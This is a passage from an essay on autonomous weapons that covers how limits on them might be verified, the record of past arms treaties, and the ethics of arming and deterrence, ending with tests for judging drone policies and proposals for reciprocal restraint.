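A more serious problem is that an army could keep unregistered drones with no glass box. The treaty organisation would therefore have to use satellite images, witnesses and enemy reports, as well as the army's own list, to choose which attacks to investigate. A random sample of 100 attacks would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one violation if 1 per cent of attacks broke the rule, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 0.1 per cent did. Altmann suggests concentrating on suspicious cases, such as reactions too fast for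 a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

Cheap drones that destroy themselves are also hard to verify. Altmann proposes that they send their data back immediately before the attack, but jamming might cut the link first, and an honest army would then struggle to prove that a pilot had marked the target. He expects verification to cost a negligible amount compared with developing and maintaining the weapons, which is plausible for a large aircraft but less so for a $500 drone. In 2024 he was still calling for development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

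### Watching tests and training

Gubrud and Altmann also thought that militarily useful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a government would find hard to hide. Their paper *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* proposes routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make and store remotely operated weapons. National intelligence agencies would look for any cheating large enough to threaten another country's security.

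Observing military exercises would probably work best for verifying limits on large swarms, because an army has to practise if it wants hundreds of drones to fight together. Observers could compare the number of operators with the number of drones. But the army could load harmless software for the visit, and a small team might be able to change a drone's list of targets without a visible test.

The argument was stronger in 2013 than it is now. Companies can do a lot of testing in simulation, while Russia and Ukraine can test new software in battle, where no inspector can safely go. A trial of software that finds tanks may also look much like a trial of software that finds people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that the behaviour of military AI can drift after deployment, so even a test conducted honestly may not show how a weapon will behave later.

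### Examining wreckage

Investigators can learn more from a recovered drone than from an inspection, because its owner has had no chance to prepare it for them. If a drone that hit a moving truck has a camera and a powerful computer but no radio or fibre-optic cable, a pilot can't have steered it just before impact. If its memory survives, investigators may also learn which objects the software could recognise.

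Investigators would have trouble showing what happened in a particular attack, since a pilot could have marked the target before launch or before the link to the weapon failed. Manufacturers can also encrypt the weapon's memory or design it to erase itself. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in an attack.

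The Russian V2U drone shows how confusing this can be. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on a drone, but in the same paper it calls the V2U fully autonomous and says that Russia already fields such systems. These statements may refer to different degrees of autonomy, but a treaty organisation could not accuse a government on the basis of such statements.

The people who recover a drone are usually its targets, so they have a stake in what the investigation finds. A neutral laboratory would help if it received the wreckage quickly and could show that nobody had altered it.

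### Monitoring chips and computing

Much of the verification research in 2025 was about the most powerful AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which drew on 18 interviews with experts, describes six layers of checks. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. If one layer failed, another might still detect cheating. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined opponent.

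*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys similar methods and describes the field as young. It assumes that governments are strongly committed to cooperation, which is a lot to assume about the United States and China. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a verification project at an American national laboratory, with help from Nvidia. Inspectors visiting a data centre can't see whether the chips are doing permitted or forbidden work, so the monitoring may have to happen on the chips themselves.

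These methods would do little about small drones. The largest AI models need data centres with thousands of chips, but an engineer can train a program to recognise trucks on one good computer and run it on a hand-sized board. The V2U contained an Nvidia computer despite American restrictions on exports to Russia.

Chip monitoring might be more useful for agreements about the large language models that advise commanders. But inspectors who detected a model being trained would still not know whether an army planned to use it, or be able to measure whether it was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz describe how INF inspectors used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They add that AI has no comparable test, because researchers don't yet understand the models' inner workings well enough to show conclusively what they will do.

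### What happened to earlier treaties

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The most relevant treaties have had very different histories:

| Agreement | How states checked it | What happened | Position in late 2026 |
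|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No inspections | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | In force, still without inspections |
| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites | Both sides limited launchers but added warheads | Expired in 1977 |
| INF, 1987 | Inspections and sensors | The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles | Ended in 2019 |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Declarations and inspections | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria cheated | In force |
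| New START, 2010 | Data exchanges, satellites and inspections | Numbers stayed limited, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 | Expired in February 2026 |

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the usual warning against trusting an unverified treaty. Soviet leaders expanded the programme after signing a treaty that banned it, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to investigate. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, so an unverified treaty can fail to reassure even the side that is breaking it.

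In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would put military and commercial secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. This objection reflects the tension Coe and Vaynman describe between verifying compliance and protecting secrets.

The chemical weapons treaty did better. Its inspectors verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Syria joined in 2013 but hid part of its stock and used chemical weapons again. Inspections failed to prevent this, although investigators later gathered enough evidence to blame the Syrian air force for several attacks. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but this power is of limited use if governments find it too awkward to invoke, and *Verifying International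 Agreements on AI* notes that no member has ever done so.

Inspections alone probably don't explain why the chemical weapons treaty did better than the biological one. Many armies had already decided that chemical weapons weren't worth the trouble, and these weapons leave traces in soil and blood, which is much more evidence than software leaves.

The nuclear agreements show the risk of limiting only what states can count. SALT I limited launchers, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. A cap on large drones could similarly encourage states to spend more on software. New START limited warheads, and its inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. But good methods did not protect the treaty once relations collapsed. Russia stopped taking part in the treaty's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of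 Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, and in September 2026 Wan and colleagues saw no sign of a successor.

They also claim, too strongly, that nothing slows the collapse of treaties without enforcement when trust declines. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, though neither ban has a verification system. Armies gain little from breaking those bans, so even a small chance of discovery may be enough to deter them.

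### Which limits could work now

The German research institute GIGA (2026) concludes that civilian technology with military uses makes traditional arms control obsolete. This is roughly right for small drones, but not for every weapon that might carry the same software.

| Limit | Best available check | Reliability at present |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on large armed drones and uncrewed ships | Satellites, exchanged data, visits to bases | Fairly good |
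| Large drones must stay away from a border or fleet | Radar and satellites | Fairly good |
| No large tests of autonomous swarms | Intelligence and observers | Fair for big tests, poor for small ones |
| A person must order every attack by a large drone | Sealed records | Poor until someone builds and tests the system |
| Small drones must not hunt people | Wreckage and witnesses | Poor; mainly trust |
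| Software must not launch nuclear weapons | None that states would accept | Trust |

A rule against drones that hunt people could still have some deterrent effect, because the chance of discovery would grow with the number of violations. If each recovered drone had an independent 1 per cent chance of providing convincing evidence, the chance of finding such evidence would pass 25 per cent after 29 drones. An army that used thousands would very probably be caught. The deterrent would be weaker if nobody believed the evidence, or if the guilty government was already under so many sanctions that more would hardly matter.

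An imperfectly verified rule is better than none if the side that obeys it could survive the other side's violation. A ban on software that hunts people probably meets this condition for most armies, since they would keep their piloted drones, artillery and software for attacking vehicles. The condition is harder to meet for a country as short of soldiers as Ukraine. If a rival broke a promise not to send swarms against a country's nuclear forces, the first violation might be decisive, so no government should leave its missiles exposed because it has such a promise.

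A weak rule is dangerous because a government may trust it too much and neglect its defences. But the main treaty proposals would still allow shelters, decoys and interceptors, and a country that had them would lose less if its rival cheated.

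## When arming could be justified

Most people who have thought about automated weapons accept some arming and object to the rest. Few believe that a state should seek the lead regardless of the consequences, or that it should renounce these weapons whatever its rivals do. States can verify only some of the limits they might agree on, so they will probably keep some of these weapons for years, and they need a way to judge which ones they can justify having.

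### The ethics of preparing for war

The traditional ethics of war covers when a state may go to war and how it may fight, but not what it may build in peacetime. Philosophers have recently begun to work on this under the name *jus ante bellum*, Latin for justice before war. In *Jus Ante Bellum*, Wertheimer recalls that a British lawyer who agreed to speak on the subject in 2010 had never heard the term. When the lawyer researched it, he found only one reference, to an anthology Wertheimer had just published.

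The law has a similar gap for weapons designed in peacetime. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its 174 parties to check that new weapons are lawful, but only a handful of states have publicly acknowledged doing such reviews. The United States, India, Iran and Israel are not parties, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. The law on war crimes generally applies only to acts connected with an armed conflict, so it rarely reaches someone who designs a bad weapon in peacetime. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that this gap matters especially for software, because engineers build legal interpretations and value judgments into a weapon years before anyone fires it.

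Harry van der Linden, a philosopher at Butler University, asked how a state should prepare for war so that it will start, fight and end wars only justly. In *Barack Obama, Resort to Force, and U.S. Military Hegemony* (van der Linden, 2009), he proposed five principles of "just military preparedness". He argued that the United States would violate all five by trying to stay dominant, and predicted more unjust interventions as a result. A year later, in *Just Military Preparedness (Jus ante Bellum)* (van der Linden, 2010), he had six principles and thought the United States satisfied none. After the bombing of Libya, he put part of the blame on just war theory in *Barack Obama as Just War Theorist*, arguing that the theory could not restrain American force while it ignored preparation for war.

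Van der Linden's objections to drones show what he thinks bad preparation does. In *Arguments against Drone Warfare* (van der Linden, 2016), he argues that drones make war too easy to start and soon spread to other countries and armed groups. By the time of *Drone Warfare and Just War Theory* (van der Linden, 2018), he wanted a ban on all armed drones and thought the case for a treaty was clearest for autonomous ones.

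One of Van der Linden's own figures complicates this conclusion. Civilians made up about 22 per cent of those killed by American drones in Pakistan in 2009, but 4 per cent or less in 2013. He takes the fall as a sign that the Americans weren't careful enough at first. If so, an army's rules and habits for using a weapon matter a great deal. That supports judging how armies prepare, but it weakens the case for banning every armed drone.

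According to Lubin, Wertheimer complained that writers on this subject start with the policies they want and then call them principles. The complaint has some merit. If the United States fails all six principles, the reason may be that it prepares badly or that van der Linden chose principles it would fail. The remedy is to apply the same tests to every state, including those one sympathises with.

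### Whether to keep an army at all

In *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020), the Australian philosopher Ned Dobos accepts that some wars are just, but argues that the drawbacks of keeping a permanent army to fight them may still be too great. He doesn't claim that they always are. Malcolm, a full-time member of the military, in a review titled *Ethics, Security, & the War-Machine*, and Swanson (2022), an anti-war campaigner, both note that Dobos leaves the question open.

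Cécile Fabre, a political philosopher at Oxford, summarises the five harms that Dobos attributes to armies: training makes soldiers less troubled by killing, armies sometimes overthrow their own governments, they can provoke the attacks they are meant to deter, leaders use them in unjust wars, and military values spread into civilian life. Automation would probably reduce the first harm, since drones do not need such training. But it could make coups easier, because a general would need fewer people to obey him.

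Fabre replies in *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism* with the case of a drowning child. A person on the shore who can't swim has no duty to rescue the child. But if she could have foreseen the danger and easily learned to swim, she did wrong by not learning. Similarly, if a state would have a duty to protect people from a likely attack, it has a duty to prepare. The duty is stronger towards people the state has itself endangered, for example by selling arms to a dictator who later attacks them.

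Fabre limits this duty in two ways. Preparing must not demand more of the state than anyone can reasonably expect, and it must not burden other people more than they can reasonably be expected to bear. The second limit matters most for automated weapons. Learning to swim endangers nobody, but a state that buys 10,000 long-range drones may frighten a neighbour into buying as many. Her argument therefore supports having a defence only within these limits.

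Dobos hopes that countries could rely more on strikes, blockades and mass non-cooperation. UNSW's *Ethics, Security, and the War Machine* (2020) quotes him as saying that history gives no reason to think violence generally works better. He has some support from the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that 53 per cent of major non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, against 26 per cent of violent ones. But most of these campaigns were against the campaigners' own governments, not an invading army. In March 2022 unarmed residents of Kherson protested against Russian occupation for weeks, and Russian troops broke up the protests. The occupation ended in November, when the Ukrainian army forced the Russians to withdraw.

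Whether arming is justified depends on a country's circumstances. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has done well without one, with help from its neighbours and a regional defence treaty, but Ukraine could not have done the same.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Philosophers had already argued for decades about nuclear weapons, which states say they keep in order not to use them. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer applied the idea of a *supreme emergency* to these weapons. He thought a state could be justified in breaking the rule against killing civilians if it faced an imminent and unusually horrifying danger. Britain may have been in that position in 1940, when it was fighting Nazi Germany alone with little except bombers. The excuse no longer applied by 1942, because the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, but most of the German civilians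 killed by British bombing died after that.

Walzer thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency "a permanent condition". Each side could destroy the other at any time, and he saw no practical way to prevent this except by threatening the same in return. "We threaten evil in order not to do it," he wrote. He found the threat defensible for the time being, but thought states had a duty to look for a way out.

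In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka described a paradox in this position. He considered a state that can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against millions of innocent people. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong because it would save nobody. It normally seems wrong to intend to do something wrong, but this intention may save millions of lives and will probably never lead to action. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

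He also noticed that a good leader might be unable to form the intention to retaliate. If she knows she ought not to retaliate when the time comes, she can't sincerely intend to. She could bluff, but her adversary might find out. A machine would solve her problem because it would retaliate whether or not there was still any reason to, but it would also retaliate after a false alarm.

The American Catholic bishops gave a more practical answer in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), accepting nuclear deterrence only under strict conditions. The weapons could serve only to prevent others from using theirs, so plans to fight and win a nuclear war were unacceptable. The country should have enough to deter an attack but not seek superiority. Deterrence also had to be a step towards disarmament, and the bishops wanted to judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely. Pope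 John Paul II had taken a similar view the year before.

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, three Catholic philosophers, thought the bishops had been too lenient. They argued in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that deterrence requires a real willingness to kill innocent people. They concluded that the West had to give it up, even if the Soviet Union did not and the West lost its freedom. Few governments could accept that conclusion, but it follows if intending to kill the innocent is always wrong.

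### The Holy See's position

The Vatican tolerated nuclear deterrence for a time, but in 2017 Pope Francis condemned possessing nuclear weapons as well as threatening to use them. In July 2024 the Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, said that modernising and expanding nuclear arsenals was making deterrence less stable, according to Pax Christi USA's *Holy See issues new statement at the second PrepCom* (2024).

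The Holy See hasn't offered autonomous weapons even temporary acceptance. In May 2025 the Holy See (2025) called human control over decisions about life and death "a moral responsibility" as well as a matter of legal accountability. In a separate statement in October, the Holy See (2025) supported the UN secretary-general's call for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It compared weapons without meaningful human control to landmines, which anyone can set off. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that in February the Holy See told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that humanity had reached "a critical juncture".

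The Holy See still accepts self-defence. On 1 May 2026, at a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Holy See (2026) quoted Pope Leo XIV's complaint that people could come to see it as a fault to be insufficiently prepared for war. He objected that such thinking goes far beyond legitimate defence. This directly challenges officials who call leading the race a duty. A moratorium would address his objection well if every major power joined, but it would be dangerous for Ukraine to adopt one alone.

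### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The bishops' conditions apply quite well to autonomous weapons. A state can have enough weapons without seeking superiority, and can consider whether each purchase makes an agreement harder to reach. But the comparison is misleading in other ways.

Nuclear deterrence works only if nobody uses the weapons. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers to make people drive carefully. Walzer answered that the babies would suffer even if there were no accidents, whereas people can live ordinary lives under a nuclear threat. But armies buy drones to use and are using them every day, so a government can't excuse an autonomous weapon by saying that it will never be fired.

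In another way, autonomous weapons are easier to justify. Sinking an invasion fleet is permissible, so threatening to do it doesn't raise Kavka's paradox. The paradox would arise if a state threatened to send swarms against a rival's cities.

It is also harder to say how many drones are enough than how many nuclear warheads are. China deterred much larger nuclear powers for decades with a few hundred warheads, because even a few that survived an attack could destroy cities. Drones wear out, get shot down and have to defeat other weapons, so the number an army needs depends partly on what its enemy has. A policy of having only enough therefore gives less guidance for drones than for nuclear weapons, though it still rules out buying more than any plausible defence would require.

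Finally, a state doesn't need autonomous weapons of its own to respond to a rival that has them. Interceptors, shelters, artillery and piloted drones may all keep the rival from gaining by an attack. The argument that a state must have these weapons because its rivals do is therefore weaker than it was for nuclear weapons.

In *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?* (2023), the American ethicist Wendell Wallach sees autonomous weapons as a continuation of Cold War deterrence, in which each side made the other more nervous by adopting faster weapons. He admits that military planners know the flaws in this logic but have little confidence that a ban could be verified, and "do not know what else to do". Even so, a state that doesn't know how to escape a dangerous situation can still avoid making it worse.

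### Six tests

These arguments suggest six tests for a government that wants to build automated weapons.

1. *Defensive purpose.* The weapons should protect people from attack, in the state's own territory or in a country that has asked for help. The range of the weapons, where the army puts them and what it trains to do with them are better evidence than speeches.
2. *Necessity.* No less dangerous means would protect those people well enough. Long-range attack drones fail this test if interceptors would do.
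3. *No dominance beyond defence.* The government should be able to say roughly how much is enough and what would make it stop buying. It may include a margin for error, but not an unlimited one.
4. *Human control.* Somebody must understand the weapon well enough to decide on the attack and answer for it. This is harder to achieve with weapons that look for people than with weapons that look for missiles.
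5. *Fair distribution of risk.* The state should not make its own people slightly safer by putting others in much greater danger, unless those others share in the benefit or the threat is grave.
6. *Sincere pursuit of limits.* The government should offer terms that would restrict its own plans and that a rival could reasonably accept.

The officials who want the weapons are a poor choice to apply the tests. In *Ethics, Security, and The War-Machine* (2020), Ned Dobos warns that a common bias towards seeing hostile intent in others usually leads officials to give too little weight to the lives of enemy soldiers and civilians. In *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* (2016), Walzer adds that the ease of using drones tempts governments to relax their own rules. He thinks American presidents did so without public debate. Legislatures and independent experts would also have biases,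 but not always the same ones.

A government might also ask for an exception in an emergency, and Walzer's two conditions can help judge that request. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", but a contest he expects to last for decades isn't an imminent danger. Ukraine did face imminent danger in 2022 and had a right to fight with every lawful weapon, but it would still have needed a far stronger excuse for a weapon that couldn't tell soldiers from civilians.

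### What the tests permit

The result depends on who is arming as well as on the policy.

| Policy | Great power | Invaded smaller state |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Fails, because it seeks dominance beyond defence | Usually impossible, but temporary superiority to recover its land can pass |
| Matching | Passes if the weapons are the least threatening ones that would work, and the state keeps offering limits | Passes most easily, but human control and care for civilians still apply |
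| Reciprocal restraint | Passes, and the state ought to seek it | Passes if the state could survive cheating by the invader |
| Unilateral restraint | Right for the worst weapons, but giving up all of them could abandon allies | Required only for weapons that would be wrong whatever the enemy did |

A great power that wants to lead could object that a lead helps it to negotiate. For example, NATO decided in 1979 to deploy American medium-range missiles in Europe, and eight years later, after they had arrived, the Soviet Union agreed to abolish missiles of that kind. But NATO had said how many missiles it would deploy, and it offered to limit them in return for Soviet limits. A government that wants a permanent lead can't make such an offer, because it would have to give up its lead.

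A great power could also argue that it needs a lead to protect a weaker ally. This may justify superiority in a particular place, such as better mines and short-range drones around Taiwan, but not an advantage over every rival everywhere. The argument for leading would be much stronger if the power could protect its ally only by keeping a broad lead, but its officials would have to show this rather than assume it.

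Matching a rival's weapons isn't automatically justified. If the United States answers every Chinese drone with one of the same kind, it may fail the test of necessity. It may also fail the test of sincerity if it opposes binding limits in Geneva while buying the weapons. After the November conference, the UN's disarmament chief urged states to start work on a strong instrument as early as the following Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times. Attending those talks would be weak evidence of a government's sincerity, and proposing a rule that would stop one of its own programmes would be more convincing.

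An invaded state can pass most of the tests more easily. Ukraine's purpose is defensive, it has few alternatives, and many of the people its drones endanger are Ukrainians who would benefit from a successful defence. But a just cause doesn't permit every method of fighting. Ukraine must obey the ban on attacking civilians even when Russia breaks it, so some unilateral restraint is compulsory.

Ukraine doesn't have to accept a limit if Russia could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. It would therefore have much more reason to refuse a ban on terminal guidance than a mutual ban on drones that hunt people.

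### Comparing expected deaths

One could try to avoid these judgments by comparing expected deaths, but the result can depend on a very small change in the probability of a much larger war. Suppose leading would reduce the chance of a war that kills a million people from 20 to 15 per cent over some period. That would save 50,000 lives on average. If leading also raised the chance of a war that kills a billion people by 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000, the extra 50,000 expected deaths would cancel the gain.

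The size of the larger war makes a great difference:

| Deaths in the larger war | Rise in its probability that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| 100 million | 0.05 percentage points |
| 1 billion | 0.005 percentage points |
| 5 billion | 0.001 percentage points |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a policy can look good in nearly every likely future and still do more harm than good on average. In a smaller example from Wallach, a commander sends an autonomous drone on a mission with an 87 per cent chance of success and a 13 per cent chance of failure. He doesn't know there is also a 1 per cent chance of unintended escalation. His decision may be reasonable, but if 50 commanders make similar decisions and the risks are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one causes an escalation.

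The comparison favors critics of racing, but it doesn't settle the question, because nobody can measure a change of 0.005 percentage points in the chance of a war that has never happened. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 can't say how much a new drone fleet would add to it.

Restraint can also make a catastrophe more likely by tempting a rival to attack. Suppose that leading adds 0.010 percentage points to the chance of the billion-death war through accidents and fear, while restraint adds 0.012 points through weakness. Leading then results in 70,000 fewer expected deaths than restraint, counting the 50,000 lives it saves in smaller wars. If restraint adds only 0.002 points, leading results in 30,000 more expected deaths, and no government could tell which case it was in.

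Tiny probabilities of huge disasters can also dominate any such sum. A campaigner may say that autonomous weapons have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. That comes to 80,000 expected deaths, more than the lives saved in smaller wars. A general may reply that falling behind carries the same risk, and neither can prove the other wrong. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, America should respond as if it were a certainty. This kind of reasoning can justify starting a war as easily as preventing one.

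Kavka proposed a rule for such cases in *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980). When all the bad outcomes are disasters, and people can judge which choice is more likely to lead to one but can't give reliable probabilities, they should pick the choice least likely to end in disaster. He thought this favoured keeping nuclear weapons over giving them up unilaterally, because Soviet domination seemed more likely after disarmament than nuclear war did under deterrence. The rule is sensible when the disasters are roughly equally bad, but less convincing when one is a thousand times worse than the other.

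The comparison is more useful for choosing between particular measures. Shelters and interceptors probably make a small war less likely without making a huge one more likely, so they look good on almost any estimate. Long-range drones near a rival's nuclear forces could change both risks by unknown amounts. A government that knows so little also has a reason to prefer small steps that are easy to reverse.

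### First steps that invite a response

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, designed a policy around such steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One state announces a small concession, invites its rival to make a similar one, and carries out its own on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing. It makes several concessions, because a suspicious rival will probably dismiss the first as a trick. If the rival responds, the next concessions can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists firmly and makes no more concessions of that kind. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to retaliate.

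This differs from unilateral disarmament because the state never gives up anything it needs to survive. In the stag hunt, a concession can also make the rival more confident that the state will hold back. But a concession that risks little is less reassuring than one that risks more, so the first step has to be small enough to be safe but large enough to reassure the rival.

President Kennedy tried something similar. On 10 June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming Western broadcasts. Eight weeks later, the two governments and Britain signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests. The speech was not the only cause. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn, and diplomats had been discussing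 a test ban for years.

The American renunciation of biological weapons had a more mixed result. In November 1969 President Nixon gave them up unconditionally and ordered the stockpile destroyed, keeping only defensive research. This made it much easier to agree on the 1972 treaty banning them everywhere. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme. Even so, the United States lost little, because its advisers had judged biological weapons unreliable and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

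The most successful exchange of pledges came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar measures. Outside estimates suggest the two sides withdrew well over 10,000 weapons. The START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. But the pledges included no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep all of its pledges. Russia still has more than 1,000 tactical warheads by most estimates.

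Rivals do not always match a state's restraint. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called this propaganda, pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and kept testing. Gorbachev resumed testing after about 18 months. In April 2022, the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites by hitting them. More than 30 countries made the same promise, but China and Russia did not.

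In the favourable cases, the United States gave up weapons that it no longer much wanted. After Germany reunified, for example, the short-range nuclear missiles the United States kept there could reach little besides Germany and its newly friendly neighbours. Bush also feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads, and Gorbachev had reason to share that fear. Armies want autonomous weapons more every year, so states may be less willing to be the first to limit them.

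A great power could still go first by accepting a limit that it can afford militarily and that its rival can see. It could keep long-range autonomous drones away from the rival's nuclear bases for a year, and offer to continue if the rival did the same in return. It could also promise not to use autonomous weapons that target people, though that would be harder to check. An invaded country is much less able to go first, but it can offer a local limit, such as stopping drone attacks on one river crossing for a week if the other side does too.
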